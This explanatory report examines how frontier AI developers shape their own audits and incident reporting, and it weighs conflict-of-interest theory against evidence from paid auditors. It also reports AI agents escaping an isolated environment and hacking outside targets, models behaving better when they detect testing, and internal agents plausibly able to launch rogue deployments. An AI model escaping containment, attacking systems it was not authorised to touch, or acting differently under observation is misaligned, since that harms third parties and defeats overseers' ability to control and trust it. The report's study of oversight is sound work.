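# Company-controlled audits and incident reporting in AI: conflicts of interest and entrenchment

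## What audits, incident reports and oversight channels are at AI companies

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Outsiders learn how safe these companies' systems are mainly by testing the models or examining the companies' practices, and from the companies' own reports of incidents, meaning events in which a system did harm or escaped its developer's control. Banks and drug makers deal with regulators that can demand information and withhold approval, but frontier developers still make most of the equivalent decisions themselves. They choose who examines them, agree with those examiners on what they may see and publish, and decide which incidents to make public. US state and EU laws have begun to limit this freedom, but only partly. Critics worry that a company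 can use this control over its own oversight to protect its market, preserve its managers' freedom of action and avoid outside regulation.

### Tests, audits and the people who run them

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Researchers usually give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR explains in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some evaluations measure capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone hack a company or build a biological weapon. If it could, the developer may train it to refuse such requests. Other evaluations look for behaviour that nobody asked for, such as lying or straying from the assigned task. If they find it, the developer may disclose the problem or postpone a release.

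An audit checks a company's claims or practices against a stated standard and ends in a conclusion others can rely on. Suppose a developer promises to block requests for help with hacking before it releases a model. An evaluator can measure how well the model hacks, and an auditor may use that result to determine whether the company kept its promise. The difficulty in AI is the standard. Evaluators told NPR that no standards govern how they work with the companies or what their reports include and leave out. Several have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions with questions about test conditions and conflicts of interest. Much of what people in the field call auditing is, for now, closer to expert review.

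Even a careful evaluation supports only limited conclusions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that results are hard to generalize beyond the test setting. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly notice when they are being tested and behave better as a result. Mallen still saw value in the exercise, which he thought gave fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks to pursue a longer-term goal. But a clean report, one that finds no serious problem, is weaker evidence than it sounds, and who paid for it may be a further reason for doubt.

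Auditors classify checks by the checker's relationship to the company. A first-party check is done by the company's own staff. A second-party check is done by someone with a business tie to the company. In AI this is usually a contractor the developer hires, while in manufacturing it is more often a customer inspecting a supplier. A third-party check is done by someone with no such tie, but AI companies use "third-party" more loosely, for almost anyone they don't employ. In September 2026, Anthropic announced the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded third-party evaluator. CNBC (2026) reported that Anthropic pays for the work directly. Accenture also has a separate deal to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. Because of these business ties, Accenture's evaluation is a second-party check under the stricter definition.

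A conflict of interest exists when someone's own interest could sway a judgement that others rely on, whether or not it does. Independence is an overseer's freedom from influence by the company it oversees. It depends partly on money, but also on who selects the overseer, sets the scope of the work, grants access, controls publication and decides whether the arrangement continues.

In the rest of this report, an outside evaluator is any organisation other than the developer that tests the developer's models or examines its practices. An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside the company, with access to internal systems and staff. Neither term implies independence in every respect. METR, a nonprofit that takes no payment for its risk assessments, lists 22 of them on its home page. It labels 19 as a "Partnership" and three as having "No company involvement". Those three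 all concern models from DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese developers that publish their models for anyone to download. Evaluators can test an unreleased model on a company's own servers only if the company gives them access.

### From training to release

During training, a developer's own staff test saved intermediate versions of the model, called checkpoints. Outsiders have rarely seen this stage, but OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 give four evaluators some access to it. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors can receive materials including checkpoints, source code and training data, and METR will conduct two assessments around OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success). OpenAI chose which evaluators to invite and agreed the terms with them.

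The developer's staff next use the model internally, often for coding and AI research, before it is available to customers. A test timed for the public launch misses whatever happens during this period, which is why METR argued in January 2025 that pre-deployment testing was an inadequate way to manage the risk. METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined this internal use. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to nonpublic information about how they used them. METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge.

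A company that gives outsiders access can still limit what the public learns. METR examined Anthropic's internal data on how fast its research was accelerating. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions. He also wrote "We redacted a lot", meaning that Anthropic had information removed from the report before publication, and accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. His reasons were commercial sensitivity and the risk of showing others how to go faster. The second may well be a good reason, but only Anthropic and METR have the information to judge it.

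Most outside testing happens shortly before release, while developers are testing a model, fixing problems and testing it again. The developer sets the launch date and therefore how long the testers get. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates models' biological capabilities, five business days with its Astra model. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four days. According to the AEF-1 standard, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which also studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. The results then usually appear in a system card, the report a company issues with a new model, which can give few details of the method. Some evaluators publish their full reports themselves.

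An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 directs the US government to evaluate frontier models for cyber capabilities before release, with up to 30 days of early access, according to Founders Pledge (2026), an organisation that advises donors. An earlier draft specified 90 days, as Defense One reported in *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The developer still decides whether to launch a model in the United States, regardless of who tested it.

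An incident can happen at any of these stages. When OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment in the summer of 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, the incident began inside the developer's own operations. A reportable incident is one that a law or a commitment obliges the developer to disclose to someone outside the company. Before a report goes out, staff must notice the event, someone must classify it as serious, and managers or their lawyers must conclude that the obligation applies. Where no obligation exists, the company decides whether to disclose the incident, unless the victim goes public first.

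A committee of the board of directors could ask for test results before a launch or an explanation after an incident. What it can do depends on the powers the board gives it and the information it receives. If management writes all its briefings, the committee relies for its information on the people it oversees.

A whistleblower is an employee who reports danger or wrongdoing to someone with the power to act on it. Whistleblowing is the one channel that the company does not open or close at will, because employees can report without being asked, although the company does control their jobs. CNBC reported that OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and OpenAI disputes their account.

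### The evaluators and their money

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies what AI agents can do without human help and whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, started it in 2022 within the Alignment Research Center, and it announced its spin-off in September 2023, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

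METR has become well funded by the standards of its field. Its *Updates* page lists about $71 million in commitments over the six months to August 2026. CNBC compared that with the $13.6 million in total contributions that METR reported to the US tax authority for 2024. The figures are not directly comparable, because donors may pay out a commitment over several years, but the increase is large even allowing for that. METR's first institutional-scale funding came through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic initiative housed at TED, which in 2024 committed about $38 million to a joint project of METR and the research institute RAND (2024). METR's donors since then include Schmidt Sciences, The Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the British government's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

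METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it turns down donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but others remain, several of which METR has disclosed. It uses large amounts of free computing on the companies' models, and it wrote that this benefit, together with its work on nonpublic models, gives it an incentive to keep relations with the companies "cordial". It shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some of the people on its projects have close personal relationships with people at the companies. It also recruits from the same small pool as the companies. Barnes has written that METR must hire people who might otherwise work at the frontier labs, so it has to compete with the labs on pay.

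Apollo Research tests whether models might covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether the developers' safeguards would detect it. Transluce, a nonprofit, is to examine what OpenAI's own alignment evaluations miss (alignment is the degree to which a model does what people intend). Both are small, like most of the field. CNBC reported that evaluators are mostly nonprofits, and Anthropic has conceded that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) warns that small assessors easily come to depend on the companies whose products they assess.

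Government institutes use public money instead. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department, both test models before deployment, but companies take part voluntarily. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has had binding enforcement powers over frontier AI since 2 August 2026.

METR, probably the most prominent of the nonprofits, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the leading developers employ thousands and have raised tens of billions of dollars. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, estimates that the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. METR's new money helps it pay salaries and refuse fees, but does not give it access to the companies.

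### The White House Accord

Outside evaluation was a specialist concern until the late summer of 2026. Then OpenAI disclosed a series of hacks by its own agents, including one against an Australian government website, and former AI company researchers publicly warned of catastrophe. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea.

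The Trump administration had until then been wary of such evaluators. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reported that officials distrusted their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. David Sacks, the president's former chief AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". But an election was weeks away, and more than seven in ten voters said in one poll that they preferred candidates who backed stricter limits on AI.

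On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. It sets out four "layers of controls and audits", which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quote at length. Under it, each company should:

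1. run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure that the models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways;
2. empower an internal team to confirm that these controls work as intended and that someone fixes any problems;
3. "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the same thing from outside;
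4. designate an independent committee of the board to oversee the work, receive reports from the internal teams and the outside evaluators, and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices, and the accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no legal force or penalties, and it assigns no agency to supervise compliance.

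The third measure lacks most of what would make it meaningful. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it sets no qualifications for auditors, no test of their independence, no methods, no reporting requirements and no duty to publish. The government neither selects nor approves the auditor, so in practice the company chooses. The fourth measure doesn't specify what the board committee must do when an auditor reports a serious problem.

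Under the third measure, an outside evaluator assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. An evaluator could therefore truthfully confirm that a weak set of controls works exactly as designed. The task as written doesn't include judging whether those controls are strong enough or whether the model is safe to release. The accord names only one recipient for the evaluator's findings, a committee of the company's own board.

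Each signatory can therefore set its own terms. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. Another Anthropic evaluator, SecureBio, needs the company's permission before it publishes, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The accord's text does not favour METR's terms over SecureBio's.

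## When a company controls its own oversight: the argument and its premises

The White House Accord lets a frontier developer choose its outside evaluator and agree on the terms. Philosophers and professional bodies use "conflict of interest" for a situation that honest people can be in too, although applying the term to this arrangement can sound like an accusation of dishonesty. The argument against company-controlled oversight is stronger when it starts from their definitions.

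### What a conflict of interest is

Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, defined a conflict of interest as circumstances reasonably believed to create a substantial risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's professional judgement about a primary interest. Because the conflict lies in the circumstances, it exists even if the person's judgement is flawless. In medicine the primary interest might be a patient's welfare. For someone evaluating an AI model, it is an accurate account of what the model can do and how dangerous it is. The secondary interest is usually money, though Thompson also counted career advancement, recognition and favours to friends. Most of these interests are legitimate, and they become a problem only when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision.

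The philosopher Michael Davis put more weight on judgement itself. As Valsan (2016) explains in *Fiduciary Duties, Conflict of Interest and Proper Exercise of Judgment*, Davis held that a person has a conflict of interest when their relationship with someone else requires them to exercise judgement in that other's service and they have an interest that tends to interfere with doing so properly. Judgement here means deciding something for which there is no algorithm. An evaluator needs almost no judgement to add up a model's correct answers, but far more to decide which dangers to test for, how hard to push the model and whether a score is alarming. AI evaluators have few agreed standards to follow, so a secondary interest can influence more of their decisions than it could if they were applying detailed rules.

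A conflict of interest also requires that somebody rely on the judgement. A security firm that privately looks for weaknesses in a developer's model is working for the developer, which wants to know about them. If the developer then cites the firm's work as a reason for the public to trust the model, the firm has a conflict of interest, because people who never hired it depend on its judgement while the developer still decides whether to hire it again. Developers also have a conflict of interest when they decide whether a model is safe to release or whether an incident is serious enough to report.

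Some reporting decisions involve no judgement. If the law plainly requires a company to report an incident and its managers are tempted to keep quiet, Davis would probably call that a potential breach of loyalty. *Conflicts of Interest and Self-Dealing in the Professions* (2004), a review essay on a book that Davis co-edited, defends a broader definition, under which a conflict of interest exists whenever a clash of interests makes it hard for someone to carry out their official duties. That definition fits incident reporting better, because the temptation to stay silent is probably strongest when the incident is so bad that nobody could dispute how to classify it.

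### Bias, corruption and capture

Davis compared a conflict of interest to dirt in a sensitive gauge, which makes the gauge work unpredictably, so nobody can correct for it. Bias is different, because anyone who knows that a gauge always reads two degrees high can subtract two. Davis also described refereeing his own son's soccer game, where he might go easy on the boy or be harder on him than a stranger would be, and couldn't tell which. In *Michael Davis' Commentary on "Taking a Position of Influence"*, he told an engineer in a similar position, "Even you cannot know whose interest you will in fact serve."

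If Davis is right, a conflict of interest makes an audit result less reliable, but we can't infer from the conflict alone which way the result is biased. An evaluator eager to look independent could be too harsh. Critics of company-controlled audits who think the results favour the company therefore need further evidence, either about how evaluators behave under pressure or about which results companies allow the public to see.

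Corruption begins when someone knowingly puts the wrong interest first, as when an evaluator takes money to hide a failed test. Davis thought that a bribe as such creates something more serious than a conflict of interest, "disloyalty at least; at worst, a crime", although the offer of a bribe can create a conflict of interest. Capture, by contrast, can occur without anyone having divided loyalties. *Conflict of Interest*, a book on governance, says the word conveys the image of a decision-maker "being caught by certain interest groups". An industry can capture a regulator whose staff have no personal stake in any company, for instance by supplying all the information they work from.

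Thompson thought that people with a conflict of interest miss the point when they reply, as they often do, that they would never let it influence them. He thought so because outsiders usually can't establish someone's motives, a serious attempt would be intrusive, and decision-makers are not always fully aware of their own motives. The Ash Center's *Avoiding conflict over conflicts of interest* quotes him and Archon Fung making the same reply to public officials, who "may deceive themselves about their motives". Experiments in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, support this. They tested people's private judgements as well as their public statements, and the results suggest that affiliation with an interested party easily influences judgement. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* cites research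 suggesting that even small gifts may influence decisions without the recipient realising it.

Conflicts of interest also differ in severity, which Thompson measured by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. Influence is more likely when the secondary interest is larger, the relationship is longer or closer, or the decision-maker has more discretion. The harm is greater when the consequences spread widely and nobody independent can review the decision. By these criteria, a conflict of interest in a frontier AI evaluation would be severe, because the evaluator has wide discretion, the consequences could be very large, and few outsiders can check the work.

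### Independence in fact and in appearance

The international code of ethics for accountants (IESBA, 2025) divides independence into two parts. Independence of mind, also called independence in fact, is a state of mind in which no outside influence compromises the accountant's professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would probably lead a reasonable and informed third party to conclude that something had compromised that judgement. This third party is a hypothetical observer with relevant knowledge who weighs everything the accountant knows or could reasonably be expected to know.

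Thompson objected to telling professionals to avoid even the "appearance" of a conflict, because he thought this made an apparent conflict sound milder than a real one and invited accusations from people who knew little of the facts. IESBA's test largely meets the second objection, because its imaginary observer is well informed. Real outsiders to an AI evaluation rarely see the contract, so they can't tell who paid, who could redact the report or who could end the work. Davis described the appearance of a conflict as something that "more information would dispel". A developer that wants credit for an independent audit therefore has a good reason to publish the audit's terms.

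IESBA lists five kinds of threat to an accountant's independence, and AI evaluators can face all of them. A self-interest threat is the risk that a financial or other interest will influence the accountant's judgement. An evaluator's hope of another contract would count, and so would the free computing METR has received. A self-review threat arises when people must assess their own or their firm's earlier work, as an evaluator would if it tested a safeguard it had helped a developer design. An advocacy threat is the risk that an accountant will promote a client's position so far that it compromises their objectivity, and Accenture's promotional deal with Anthropic could create one. A familiarity threat is the risk of becoming too sympathetic to a client after a long or close relationship, and evaluators who work inside a company for months are exposed to it. An intimidation threat comes from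 actual or perceived pressure. An evaluator can feel pressure without anyone making a threat if it knows that the company could withdraw access at any time.

An evaluator that refuses company money avoids only part of this. But the accountants' code doesn't treat every threat as disqualifying. The accountant must judge whether the threat is acceptably low and, if it isn't, remove its cause, apply a safeguard that reduces it, or turn down the work.

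### Six points of control

A company can compromise an evaluator's independence at six points: selection, payment, scope, access, publication and continuation. At each point, it can change what the public learns without anyone publishing a false statement. Suppose a developer wants an outside opinion on whether its new model could help criminals break into computer networks.

A developer's control over its own oversight begins with choosing the evaluator. If three competent evaluators are available and one tests less aggressively than the others, the developer can hire that one. It can then truthfully announce that a respected outside organisation examined the model and found no serious problem.

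Payment can influence an evaluation even when it doesn't depend on the result. A fixed fee might cover only two weeks' work, which limits the tests the evaluator can run, even if it reports them honestly. If an expert could defend rating a finding as either "moderate" or "high" risk, the hope of a second contract may determine which rating the evaluator chooses.

The developer can also narrow the scope of the audit. If the contract covers only the public chatbot, the evaluator never examines the version the company's own engineers use, which has fewer restrictions and more tools. The evaluator can still correctly report that the public chatbot refused every dangerous request.

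Limited access has a similar effect. An evaluator who sees only a model's final answers may truthfully report finding no sign of deliberate deception, even though the evidence was in reasoning records they couldn't read. More access can support a stronger conclusion. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the depth of access in its Frontier Risk Report project helped it state a bound on risk without the caveats that previous projects had needed.

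A developer's control over publication can also mislead readers. Suppose a draft report describes ten attempts by a model to break into a test network, two of them successful. The developer removes the two successes because the details could help real attackers, which may be a good reason. The eight remaining accounts are all true, but a reader who doesn't know about the redaction will conclude that the model is worse at hacking than it is.

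The developer controls whether an assessment continues and whether the evaluator is invited back. It may also have negotiated a silent exit, the right to leave an assessment without the public learning that it took part. After a few years, the public record consists of reports from assessments the company chose to finish, by evaluators it chose to keep. Even if each report is honest, together they can give too favourable a picture.

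This selection effect can be strong. Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and each evaluator has a 30% chance of missing it. If the company must publish the only evaluation, the chance of a clean report is 30%. If it can quietly commission four evaluations and publish whichever it likes, the chance that at least one evaluator misses the flaw, giving it a clean report to publish, is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%, assuming the evaluators' mistakes are independent.

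Suppose a reader initially puts the chance of the flaw at 50%, and a model without the flaw always gets a clean report. After a clean report from a single compulsory evaluation, the reader should lower that estimate to about 23%. If the company picked the report from four, the estimate should fall only to about 43%, even though no evaluator distorted a result or knew about the others. The effect would usually be smaller in practice, because real evaluators use overlapping methods and tend to miss the same things.

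### The argument in numbered steps

The case that control over oversight protects a company can be put as five premises and a conclusion:

1. The company holds some of the six controls over the people who assess it.
2. The company gains when the published results are favourable.
3. Published results therefore tilt in the company's favour, because evaluators bend or because only favourable results surface.
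4. Audiences treat the results as independent.
5. Customers, investors, directors and officials base decisions about the company on those results.
6. So the company's position is safer than it would be if people had accurate and complete results.

All five premises are empirical, but some are much easier to check than others. Anyone who can read the contracts can establish which controls the company holds. The company plausibly gains from favourable results when it publishes them. This is less true of results it learns privately, because a developer would much rather hear about a dangerous flaw before release than after. A sensible company might therefore want its systems tested very rigorously, even if it wants the published reports to be very mild.

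The most disputed step is the inference that published results will therefore tilt in the company's favour. It assumes that evaluators bend their findings to suit clients, or that companies suppress unfavourable results. Evaluators have a reason not to bend, since approval from an evaluator known to always favour its clients is worth little to them. This restrains evaluators provided that outsiders sometimes discover their mistakes. The best evidence on whether bending happens comes from field experiments on paid auditors in other industries. The effect of suppression depends on what companies are allowed to suppress and how often they do so, but suppression leaves little public evidence.

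If audiences knew about the bias and discounted the results by the right amount, the company would gain nothing from it. The argument therefore assumes that audiences discount too little. Disclosing the conflict doesn't reliably correct this. Thompson warned that patients may become more trusting after a disclosure, when they should be more wary. Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest* describes research in which disclosure made advisers feel free to give more biased advice, because they had warned their listeners. Audiences can also discount too much, in which case an honest developer gets no credit for a good result.

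The premise about decisions could also fail. The accord doesn't require any outside body to act on an evaluator's findings, so a flattering report might change nothing. But people can also rely on evaluations when they decide not to act. A legislator who drops a bill because the companies already have outside evaluators has relied on the evaluations, even without reading one.

These steps could bias the published record in the company's favor even if no one acts with bad intent. A safety team may choose an evaluator it has worked with before because launch is close. A lawyer may remove a passage that could be expensive in court, and the communications staff may lead with the good news. Each of them can defend the decision, and the evaluator may sincerely believe that a borderline result was reassuring.

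### Three kinds of entrenchment

Entrenchment is the use of rules or institutions to make a company's market position, its leadership or its freedom from regulation harder to challenge. Success alone is not entrenchment. If customers switch to a developer's model because an accurate report shows that it is safer, the report has served its purpose. A company entrenches itself to the extent that its position depends on oversight it has shaped.

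Entrenchment in the market is the most familiar kind. Businesses that can't judge a model themselves may buy from a developer with a clean report. A smaller rival that evaluators have no time to examine would then lose the sale, even if its model is safer. Rules that only large companies can afford to follow may have a similar effect, which the theory of regulatory capture covers.

Control by the company's leaders raises a separate problem because their interests can differ from the company's. If management withholds bad results from its own board and investors as well as from outsiders, directors have little reason to delay a launch that the chief executive wants, or to replace the chief executive. Shareholders might have preferred a delay if they had known about the results.

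The third kind is freedom from regulation. Thompson observed that when the public and officials distrust a profession, they are likely to demand more external regulation. The National Academies named accounting as a profession in which failures to follow its own ethical codes had led to this. AI developers therefore have a strong interest in appearing well supervised. Legislators may reasonably decide to wait if outside evaluators are finding the problems and companies are fixing them, but if the companies have shaped the results, that decision is based on information the companies controlled.

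A company's freedom from regulation, its market position and its leaders' job security may not increase together. A strict law requiring expensive audits would reduce every developer's freedom from regulation but might strengthen the largest developers' market position. A company's leaders could also use a favourable audit to keep their jobs while the company loses customers.

### Four test cases

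A company might pay an auditor whom a public body has chosen by lot. The company would still control payment, the one of the six controls that critics usually mention first, but it couldn't use the next contract as a reward if every audit had a new draw and a fee fixed in advance. Some conflict of interest would remain. The review essay on the professions quotes Michael Bayles, who argued that changing how clients pay professionals only reverses the effect of the conflict between them and never removes it. Professionals paid by the hour gain by doing too much, and those paid a flat fee gain by doing too little. A lazy auditor may miss the same problems as a lenient one, so someone would have to check the quality of the work. Assignment by lot also doesn't address access or redaction if the company still controls them.

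In METR's pilot, which is close to the opposite case, the evaluator was unpaid and the companies could redact its report. METR disclosed in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that redactions had removed several interesting details supporting its key claims, and that the report did not flag all of these removals. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication, explicitly as notice and not for approval, so it kept control over whether to publish. But it also wrote that it depended on strong working relationships with the companies, which influenced its offer of a silent exit and led it to set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases it refrained from making an unflattering claim. METR's account is good evidence that an evaluator can feel pressure from a company even when the company doesn't pay it.

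A public inspector paid by the taxpayer may be completely free to publish but still need the company's permission to inspect. The UK's AI Security Institute is roughly in this position. An inspector who expects a harsh report to end this access has a reason to soften the report, and the reason sounds public-spirited because some access seems better than none. If the whole institute comes to see its task as keeping the companies comfortable, the problem has moved from conflict of interest towards capture. A legal right of entry would remove much of this pressure.

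The last case is a careful company that really wants criticism. It hires the toughest evaluator it can find, gives it plenty of time and publishes everything. The resulting oversight isn't biased, so the argument fails for this company, at least for now. The company still has a conflict of interest, because that depends on its circumstances rather than its intentions. Outsiders can't easily distinguish it from a company that has merely learned to look careful. They also can't be sure that it will behave the same way next year, when it may have a new chief executive or a competitor about to launch. The company could address both doubts by giving up the controls it says it doesn't want to use. A sincere company loses less by doing this than an insincere one, so the decision gives outsiders some evidence of sincerity.

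### The developers' case for keeping some control

Developers give their reasons in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI, on its member firms' practices. The Forum supports outside assessment as a complement to a company's internal safety work and considers independent judgement one feature of a good assessment. It also wants assessors to receive only the information they need and developers to protect intellectual property such as training data and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its safeguards, so the Forum expects assessors to show that they can handle privileged access responsibly before they get it.

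This is a good argument for limiting how evaluators get access. They can work on the company's premises or machines without taking a copy of the weights. The argument also justifies turning away evaluators with poor security, but the company doesn't need to be free to choose among those who meet the standard, and a government body or an accreditor could do the vetting. Limiting access to the "minimum necessary" is reasonable, but if the company alone decides what is necessary, it can block an evaluator's most useful questions along with the dangerous ones.

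Trade secrets and hazardous details justify some redaction. A report doesn't need to contain working instructions for an attack or a description of a new training method. These reasons don't justify hiding that a redaction took place or removing a conclusion because it is embarrassing. An evaluator who has seen the full text can tell readers roughly what is missing and whether it affects the conclusion.

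The Forum's argument from expertise concerns how assessors are selected and what they assess. Few organisations can do this work, their methods vary in quality, and specialists who understand both AI and a field such as biosecurity are rare. Developers know their own systems best, and the Forum describes them as engaging assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". Developers should advise evaluators on where to look, but a distinction the Forum draws gives a reason not to let them decide alone. It separates assessments that confirm the developer's work from those that apply the assessor's own methods. Confirmation stays within the developer's framework, so a company that commissions nothing else has effectively decided which risks outsiders will look for. Assessors using their own methods may find risks that the framework doesn't cover.

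The same Frontier Model Forum report calls for sustainable funding for assessors, but none of its reasons supports making an evaluator's income depend on the company's goodwill or letting a company leave an assessment in secret. There is a practical reason to offer a secret exit while participation is voluntary, because a company that dislikes the terms can refuse to take part. METR made this offer in a pilot that needed the companies' cooperation. The reason rests on the companies' bargaining power rather than on security or expertise, so it would largely disappear if the law required them to take part.

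## Does choosing and paying the auditor bias the audit?

It is hard to test whether AI evaluators skew their findings to suit the developers that choose them, because there is rarely an independent measurement to compare their reports with. Pollution audits are easier to check because a second team can measure the same chimney a few days later and compare its reading with the auditor's. The best evidence on paid auditors comes from an experiment that did this at several hundred plants in western India.

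### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on this system. Each plant in the experiment normally hired and paid a private audit firm, which had to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and send its report to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed inaccurate reports. Yet the paper found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were presumably not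 taking all the measurements.

Working with the regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. They left 240 plants under the old system and changed four things for the other 233, which they had picked at random:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, so no money came from the plant.
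- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks. They called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, they paid auditors for accuracy. The half whose readings best matched the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees an audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year they also ran backchecks at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For suspended particulate matter, an air pollutant with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, the auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit, but the backchecks found 59% above it. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. The backcheck readings didn't cluster there, as they would have if plants were cleaning up exactly as much as the law requires.

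| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Backcheck particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Average pollution after the experiment | (baseline) | 0.21 standard deviations lower |
| Readings actually within the limit after the experiment | 57% | about 60% (difference not significant) |

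The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one. The improvement therefore can't be explained by honest firms joining the new system. The firms evidently knew how to produce an accurate audit and did so when it was in their financial interest.

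Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), almost entirely because of cleaner water. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though the researchers had reasons to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the cuts came from the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues traced this to the regulator's enforcement. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

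The experiment is strong evidence that the package worked, but it doesn't show how much random assignment or central payment would have achieved alone. Every plant in the treatment group got the whole package, and the sample was too small to test the parts separately. The parts also depend on each other. An assigned auditor might still take a bribe if nobody repeats the measurements, and a well-paid auditor still has a reason to please a plant that can dismiss them. There is weaker evidence about accuracy pay. Reported pollution at the treated plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began, but this is a comparison over time, so something else might have changed then.

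The Gujarat experiment therefore doesn't prove that having someone other than the company pay the auditor is enough. It also lasted only two years, and the researchers warned that the people doing the backchecks might eventually collude with the auditors.

### Bond ratings and factory audits

Two studies without random assignment come closer to isolating the effect of who pays. In the early 1970s, the American credit rating agency Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while its competitor Standard and Poor's (S&P) charged investors. In July 1974, S&P began charging issuers too. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher before S&P made the change. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

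Comparing two agencies' ratings of the same bond helps rule out general economic changes, which should have affected both agencies. S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, which lowered the issuer's interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point and saved it $51,000 a year in 1974. Ratings rose only where the conflict of interest was greater, which Jiang and colleagues measured by higher expected fees or lower credit quality.

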